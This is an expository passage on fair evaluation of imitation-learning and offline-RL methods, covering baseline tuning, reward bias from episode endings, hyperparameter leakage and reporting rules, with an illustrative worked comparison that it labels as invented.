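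Part of the claimed gain remained. On Tool-Hang, which requires precise insertion, flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58%, averaged over three networks. Pan and colleagues tested a popular explanation, that demonstrators solve a task in several ways and regression learns a useless average of them. When a flow policy carried out the average of 64 sampled actions, its success on Tool-Hang fell only from 80% to 76%. When they recorded new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in a given situation, the gap between flow and regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8.

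They attribute the remaining advantage to adding noise during training and refining the action in steps. A simple two-step policy with both features performed about as well as the flow policies.

Pan and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run and, in their main comparison, the best network for flow and for regression separately. This rule doesn't obviously favour regression, since it was applied to both methods. But a user who can't measure success, and so can't select this way, might see a larger gap between them.

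#### No single recipe for a strong baseline

Preventing overfitting, Li and colleagues' remedy for BC, doesn't work on every task. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built a simulated manipulation benchmark with scripted demonstrations that resemble human ones. They trained flow policies on 10,000 to 30,000 episodes and found that success generally stayed steady or improved while validation loss rose. On both tasks in this experiment, stopping at the lowest validation loss would have given a much worse policy than the final one.

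They suggest that an overfitted policy may follow the nearest recorded movement more closely and so avoid unfamiliar states, but they have not tested this directly. Their experiments differ from Li and colleagues' in almost every respect, including the amount of data, so both findings can be right. Stopping BC at the lowest validation loss may be fair to it on one task but severely hurt its performance on another.

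Action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before observing again, matters even more. On two of Park and Levine's tasks, policies that chose 25 actions at a time worked, while policies that chose one at a time failed almost completely. The policies trained on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, so a lack of data can't explain the failures. On these tasks, a new method with chunking would easily beat BC without chunking, regardless of the method's other changes.

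Tuned BC can also fall short of the demonstrator. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests imitation in a table game where players steer pegs to hit a ball. With five seeds per dataset, BC scored about 0.015 fewer goals per episode than the demonstrator, whether it trained on 80,000 or 5 million recorded steps. The gap is small, and the confidence intervals for the different dataset sizes overlap. The network had only two layers of 64 units, which may have contributed to the gap. When BC was trained on human recordings, its peg drifted after collisions to the edge of the board, where the demonstrators rarely went. Errors seldom compound this way in the simulated robot tasks.

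### Rewards hidden in episode endings

A weak baseline makes a new method look better by comparison. The rule for ending episodes can raise an adversarial method's own score by giving it information about the task that isn't in the demonstrations. GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. This reward is always positive, so on tasks like Hopper, where falling ends the episode, the policy gets more total reward the longer it stays upright, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

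Suppose the classifier has learned nothing and gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode of n steps is worth

(1 − 0.99^n)/(1 − 0.99)

With a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls after 50 steps collects a total of 39.5, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects almost exactly 100. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the robot to stay upright without any demonstrations. If the reward is −1 per step, the totals become −39.5 and −100, and the robot learns to fall as soon as possible.

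On Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy using an untrained classifier that gave D = 0.5 for every state-action pair, and the policy still scored higher than BC. BC was handicapped because it had learned from thinned recordings, and the reward already encoded part of the desired behavior. If GAIL had produced the same policy, a reader could easily have taken its lead over BC as evidence of successful imitation.

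The bias hurts when the task is to finish quickly. On a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks, the always-positive reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, because finishing the task would have ended the reward. A better classifier doesn't solve this. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, considered a perfect classifier that gives a reward of R for each correct action and nothing for a wrong one. One step before the goal, finishing yields R, while alternating wrong and correct actions forever yields γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. The second amount is larger whenever γ exceeds about 0.62, and it reaches about 50R when γ is 0.99.

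To choose a reward formula that suits the task, a researcher has to know whether long episodes are good or bad. A researcher who tries several formulas and keeps the one with the highest return gets this information through leakage from the ground-truth reward.

#### Absorbing states

The problem arises because the standard set-up implicitly gives a reward of 0 at every step after an episode ends. In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves. They train the classifier on this state in both the demonstrator's and the policy's episodes, so it learns a reward for the state as it does for any other.

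In the example, a robot that falls after 50 steps now also collects the absorbing state's reward at every later step. Discounted to the start of the episode, those rewards add up to 60.5 times the absorbing state's reward. If the untrained classifier gives a reward of 1 in that state too, the total is 39.5 + 60.5 = 100, the same as for staying upright. Falling earns less than staying upright only after the classifier learns that the demonstrator doesn't fall. With this change, the simulated arm learned from the human demonstrations.

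Orsini and colleagues measured how much the handling of episode endings affects comparisons between reward formulas. In five of their ten tasks, longer episodes generally meant better behaviour. GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks when there were no absorbing states. Adding absorbing states removed that lead, and the positive reward then did relatively poorly on Humanoid and the pen task. Every formula got the same search in both cases, so equal tuning budgets would not have revealed the cause.

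#### Tasks that can end in several ways

Jena and colleagues argued that absorbing states work less well when an episode can end in either success or failure. They used small grid tasks and 1,000 recorded episodes per task. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first unlock a door. In GoToDoor, it must open the red door, but opening any of four doors ends the episode. In RedBlueDoors, it must open the red door before the blue one, which ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava also ends the episode. These are the success rates:

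| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned, with absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
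| Learned, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A constant penalty solves the Empty environment without any demonstrations, so a perfect score there is no evidence of imitation. On GoToDoor, the method with an absorbing state did about as well as opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues think the absorbing state's reward outweighed everything else, and since all endings lead to the same absorbing state, the policy earned little extra reward for choosing the red door.

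This is weaker evidence against absorbing states than it appears from the table. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, using three seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. They recommend AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. This reward has its own bias on robots that must stay upright. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the untrained policy and gives it mostly negative rewards, and Kostrikov and colleagues observed that the policy often learns to end the episode as a result.

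#### Fixed-length episodes

A benchmark can avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. In the documentation for the code library presented in *IMITATION*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) recommend this because varying episode lengths have confounded earlier evaluations. In their versions of Hopper, Walker and Ant, a robot that falls has to keep acting until the time limit. The learned reward then accumulates over the same number of steps in every episode, so the policy can't increase its total reward by prolonging or shortening one.

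Their published returns, averaged over five seeds, convert to these normalised scores:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| BC | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

GAIL still beats BC on four of the five robots, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on episode endings, but the average difference is only about 0.04. AIRL's score on Ant is far below the 0.82 in Fu and colleagues' paper, which used a custom version of Ant. Gleave and colleagues did not run the same methods with early endings, so these scores can't show how much of any lead in earlier results came from them.

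Fixed-length episodes waste simulator steps when the agent falls early and spends the rest of the episode on the ground. They also don't suit tasks that naturally end, such as opening a door, unless the simulator keeps running after the door is open. Absorbing states are an alternative in those cases, but they require access to the environment's code or a wrapper around it, which Jena and colleagues note is not always possible.

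## Proposed rules for tuning and reporting

Since leakage, unequal tuning and lucky runs need different remedies, a careful comparison has to combine several of the rules that researchers have proposed.

### Which information may guide the search

Hussenot and colleagues propose the strictest rule against leakage, which is that tuning may use only information available to the intended user. For a method meant to learn from recordings alone, this rules out even running candidate policies. What counts as leakage therefore depends on the intended user. Choosing a BC configuration by state divergence is fine if the user has a simulator, but not if the paper's main argument for BC is that it doesn't need one.

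Two benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings that include rewards, apply a similar idea by separating tasks. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) designate some tasks in each domain for tuning and others for final evaluation. They wanted to correct the over-optimistic expectations created by tuning in the simulator, since few real users can test policies so freely.

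*RL Unplugged*, by Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, allows researchers to choose settings by running policies in the environment on some tasks but not on others. Where this is not allowed, the default is to use the settings that worked best overall on the tuning tasks from the same domain. Atari has nine tuning games and 37 test games, and one set of simulated control problems has five tuning tasks and four test tasks. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that tuning in the environment favours methods with more hyperparameters over more robust ones.

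On the Atari games, the reinforcement learning algorithm DQN did much worse on the test games than on the tuning games, and Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that it is not robust to the choice of settings. The two groups contain different games, so this comparison is less controlled than choosing twice from the same policies.

A split by task would be a hard test for sensitive imitation methods, as Hussenot and colleagues' results with borrowed settings on Humanoid showed.

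### Reporting scores by the number of policies tested

Some users can measure success for a few policies but not for hundreds. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting a method's expected best score for every number of policies that a user might be able to test. This is a best-of-n curve in which n counts tested policies instead of trained ones. They drew such curves from another team's published results on Hopper, assuming that the user picks policies at random:

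| Algorithm | 1 policy tested | 2 tested | 4 tested | 8 tested | All tested | Policies available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1794 | 2057 | – | – | 2179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1773 | 1954 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 | 30 |
| CRR | 1013 | 1339 | 1545 | 1636 | 1668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1148 | 1439 | 1691 | 1795 | 12 |

An ordinary results table would report only the scores obtained after testing every policy. CQL easily beats BC on those scores, but it had ten times as many policies to choose from. When only three policies are tested per method, BC scores 2179 and CQL scores 2072. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight tests.

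BC's curve stops at three policies, so these data don't show whether a longer BC search would have kept up with CQL. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own experiments on energy management, stock trading and industrial control with equal search budgets. BC was again competitive when the user could test only a few policies.

Assuming that policies are picked at random is pessimistic for a user with a good proxy, who could rank them and test only the most promising. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's method allows this, but the picks are then no longer independent, so the results must be averaged over several complete searches. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also caution that an expected best score ignores the harm a bad policy might do during its test, which makes the curve unsuitable for risky applications such as driving.

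### Final runs and statistics

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a two-stage experiment. Researchers first run every configuration several times and choose the best, then run that configuration in a separate experiment. Between the stages, they check whether any of the best values lies at the edge of its range. If one does, they widen the range and search again. A team comparing methods should do this check for every method and count the additional trials, or the extra search becomes another source of unequal tuning.

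The guide also warns against dropping bad runs. Scientists who study learning in rats sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to discard a seed.

For final scores, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends averaging the middle half of the normalised scores from all runs and tasks, and reporting this interquartile mean with a bootstrap confidence interval. One task with extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. The median may not change even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the tasks, and it needs many more runs to become stable.

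A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much the interquartile mean might change with different seeds. If a method has ten runs on each task, a program draws ten runs with replacement from each task's set and recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only three runs per task, the interval tends to be too narrow. To compare two methods, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because two overlapping intervals don't show that the methods are equal.

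These statistics deal with luck in the final runs, not with leakage or unequal tuning.

### What a paper should disclose

Omi and colleagues recommend that every paper report its search ranges, search procedure, tuning budget and rule for choosing the winning configuration, along with the settings that affect performance most. They also want competing methods to be compared using the same environment version, normalisation, evaluation budget and checkpoint rule. Researchers shouldn't copy a competing method's score from an older paper unless they know that these details match.

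Teams should also name their tasks in advance and report results for each one separately. Omi and colleagues searched 8,000 random subsets of their continuous-control datasets for ones that favoured particular methods, and found subsets of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ came clearly first. A team that chooses its tasks after seeing the results could favour a method in the same way without changing any scores.

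Hussenot and colleagues add that papers should compare methods by their sensitivity to settings and by how well settings transfer between tasks, as well as by peak performance. The average return across all configurations in the search is a simple measure of sensitivity. It is the return a user would expect from picking a configuration at random, and calculating it requires no further training.

Conference checklists now include some of these requests. The machine learning reproducibility checklist, which NeurIPS introduced for submissions in 2019, covers the range of hyperparameters considered, the method for choosing among them and the exact number of runs. The later NeurIPS paper checklist also covers error bars and computing resources. Under its guidelines, authors should disclose whether preliminary or failed experiments used more compute than the paper reports, which would reveal a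 long unreported search if they answer honestly.

But these forms only require teams to disclose how they chose their settings. A team that chose every setting by test return can say so and satisfy the checklist in full, so the forms help readers identify leakage but don't prevent it.

Shared code helps teams avoid weak baselines. Gleave and colleagues built their library partly because small implementation differences can weaken a baseline and produce a spurious gain for the new method. They publish the hyperparameters behind their benchmark scores, so another team can start from a baseline that is known to work.

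### Rules for physical robots

On a real robot, the person running the test can influence the score. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) compared three kinds of testers on two tasks: people who had recorded the demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the model's developers. The developers got better results. They noticed where the robot tended to succeed and placed the objects there in later attempts, although the placement looked random.

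Yakefu and colleagues use fixed starting scenes. They set aside some demonstrations, overlay the first image of one on the live camera picture, and have the tester move the objects until the two match. For direct comparisons, they propose a blind procedure so that the tester can't favour either model. The tester prepares the scene before a computer randomly picks the model, and never learns which one is running.

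Yakefu and colleagues' online service, which offers ten robots and 30 tabletop tasks, uses the fixed scenes but not yet the blind procedure. Teams run their models on their own computers, so the researchers can't verify that a submission uses the model it names. A team could also fit its policy to the fixed scenes, though the researchers have seen no sign of this. The rules cover only the final test, so a team still has to explain in its paper how it chose the policy it submitted.

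### Whether researchers follow the rules

Adoption of these rules has been uneven. After the release of D4RL and RL Unplugged, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov wrote that most comparisons of offline methods still reported the best settings found by testing in the environment, often without giving the number of trials. Omi and colleagues note that papers have copied scores between incompatible versions of the D4RL environments.

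Even the researchers who proposed a rule don't always apply it. Orsini and colleagues' study of adversarial imitation scored every design choice by return, although all ten of its authors also worked on Hussenot and colleagues' paper, published the same year. Scoring by return is defensible because the study was about which choices can work best, but most readers will use its recommendations to set up methods for tasks without a reward.

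Researchers seem to adopt statistical rules more readily than rules about what information tuning may use. Omi and colleagues use the interquartile mean and publish their search ranges, but they still select by return. Reporting a different average takes almost no effort, whereas giving up the return usually lowers a method's score. This example doesn't establish how common compliance is.

### A worked comparison

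Suppose a team wants to compare an adversarial imitation method with BC on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The intended user has demonstrations and a simulator but no reward. The team could proceed as follows.

1. Before training anything, it publishes the tasks, the demonstrations, the rule for ending episodes and the search range for every setting, with the origin of each range. It commits to using final checkpoints and to selecting by state divergence, the best proxy in Hussenot and colleagues' experiments.
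2. For each method and task, it draws 25 random configurations and trains each with one seed.
3. It calculates the state divergence of every policy over ten episodes and records the winners before anyone looks at a return.
4. It trains each winner on ten fresh seeds and measures the average return. These scores form the first column of the results.
5. It then calculates the returns of all the policies from the search, picks the configuration with the highest return for each method and task, and trains that on ten fresh seeds. These scores form the second column.
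6. It draws a best-of-n curve from the 25 returns for each method and task.

The following table shows what each safeguard costs, starting from a weak comparison that tunes only the new method and copies BC's scores from an older paper:

| Step | Added training runs | Total | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the new method only | 125 | 125 | – |
| Same search for BC | 125 | 250 | Unequal tuning |
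| Ranges and tasks declared in advance | 0 | 250 | Ranges or tasks chosen to suit one method |
| Selection by state divergence | 0 | 250 | Leakage |
| Ten fresh seeds for the proxy's winners | 100 | 350 | Lucky runs |
| Ten fresh seeds for the return's winners | Up to 100 | Up to 450 | Unknown dependence on the return |
| Best-of-n curves | 0 | Up to 450 | Unknown effect of the tuning budget |

The configurations selected by return need fewer than 100 runs if both rules sometimes pick the same configuration. Avoiding leakage is one of the safeguards that take the least compute. Calculating state divergence takes 2,500 test episodes, or at most 2.5 million simulator steps, while the adversarial search alone would take 125 million steps at a million per run.

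The protocol does not show what other draws of 25 configurations would have found. Repeating the search to find out would add 250 runs each time, plus the final runs for any newly selected configurations. The best-of-n curves are also rough. With 25 trials, the confidence bands that Lourie, Cho and He proposed give an upper bound for only the first four points.

#### Reading the two columns together

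These invented results show what the team might find:

| Task | Adversarial, by proxy | Adversarial, by return | BC, by proxy | BC, by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Walker | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

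The gap between a method's two columns measures how much the method depends on information its users won't have. The gap averages 0.25 for the adversarial method and 0.03 for BC. If scores have a spread of 0.10 across seeds, each average has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the adversarial method clearly depends on the return, while BC may not depend on it at all.

The adversarial method beats BC by 0.16 when the team selects by return, but loses by 0.06 otherwise. Without the return, it still wins on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, so these results don't mean that users should always choose BC. It loses on Ant and Humanoid, where a researcher could improve it by making it less sensitive or by finding a better proxy.

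To tell which of these is the problem, the team can add the average return of all 25 configurations, which is also the first point of the best-of-n curve. The share of the possible tuning gain that the proxy recovers is

(score by proxy − average configuration) / (score by return − average configuration)

In the normal model without seed noise, this share equals ρ, the correlation between the proxy and the true score. If the average adversarial configuration scores 0.60, the proxy recovers 0.13 of a possible 0.38, or about a third. A small gap can mean that the proxy works well, that settings hardly matter, or that every configuration failed.

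The interquartile mean would put the adversarial method ahead instead. If all ten seeds scored their task's average, the interquartile means for selection by proxy would be 0.83 for the adversarial method and 0.81 for BC, because trimming the lowest quarter of runs removes all the failed runs on Humanoid. The average shortfall from the demonstrator's score still favours BC, at 0.21 compared with 0.27 for the adversarial method. With only five tasks, a team should publish every task's score and not rely on one summary.

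### Objections and replies

#### Cost to small groups

Omi and colleagues averaged about six GPU-hours per policy. At that rate, 450 runs would take 2,700 GPU-hours, or about two weeks on eight GPUs. Many laboratories could manage that, but not all, and large pretrained robot models take far more compute to train. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues similarly that requiring many more seeds would exclude most groups, because running five on each of 50 or more Atari games can take over 1,000 GPU-days.

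Any group can use the safeguards that need no training. A small group can also save up to 100 runs by using five fresh seeds instead of ten, which makes the intervals about 40% wider. Cutting the search from 25 configurations to ten saves 150 runs, but in the normal model it lowers each method's expected best score by about 0.43σ, so it hurts sensitive methods most. Using fewer seeds is therefore the better way to save runs when the expected difference between the methods is large.

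Groups can also reuse other people's runs. Omi and colleagues released all their trained policies with scores and settings, so another team could calculate a proxy for them and measure the gap between the two selection rules without training anything.

#### Proxies that favour one method

No selection proxy is neutral towards every method. Selecting by action error favours BC, and selecting by state divergence may favour PWIL because its reward comes from a related distance.

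One reply is to use a second proxy with a different bias. The search has already produced the policies, so this adds at most 100 final runs, and a ranking that holds under both proxies is more convincing. Another is to let each method use its own selection rule, as long as the rule doesn't use the return. The comparison then ranks each training algorithm together with its selection rule, which is what a user needs, but it can't show which training algorithm is better. A common proxy is better for that.

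In this example, the first column may still be slightly too optimistic, because Hussenot and colleagues validated state divergence against the true return on the same five robots. A user with a new robot has no such evidence that it works.

#### Settings inherited from earlier work

A team that never looks at the return still uses settings that others tuned on it. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov built their search ranges from values in earlier papers, which they describe as common practice, and many of those papers had tuned on return. A default learning rate or network size may also have been tuned this way.

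Reusing a setting from earlier work is leakage only if the user couldn't have had the information. Anyone can read old papers, so a setting that worked on several other robots is legitimate prior knowledge for a new one. But if earlier researchers tuned a setting on Humanoid, testing it on Humanoid again doesn't fairly show how it would perform on an unfamiliar robot. Listing where each tuning range came from lets readers tell these cases apart, but it doesn't remove the advantage of an older method with years of tuning behind it. A task newer than both methods would be a better test.

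#### Benchmarks that a whole field has tuned on

Researchers have tested imitation methods on the same few robots for about a decade. Methods that do badly on them rarely get published, and new methods build on the published ones, so the field as a whole selects methods by return even if every team follows the rules. D4RL's separate evaluation tasks don't prevent this, because their scores are public and influence what researchers try next.

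Seed noise accounts for little of the problem if teams use enough runs. Suppose 50 equally good methods each report an average over five tasks and ten seeds, with a spread of 0.10 between seeds. The best of them would appear only about 0.03 better than it is. The larger risk is that methods really have improved on these particular robots without improving at imitation in general. Fresh seeds and proxy selection can't detect this, but testing on new tasks can, provided that researchers replace those tasks before the field has tuned on them too.
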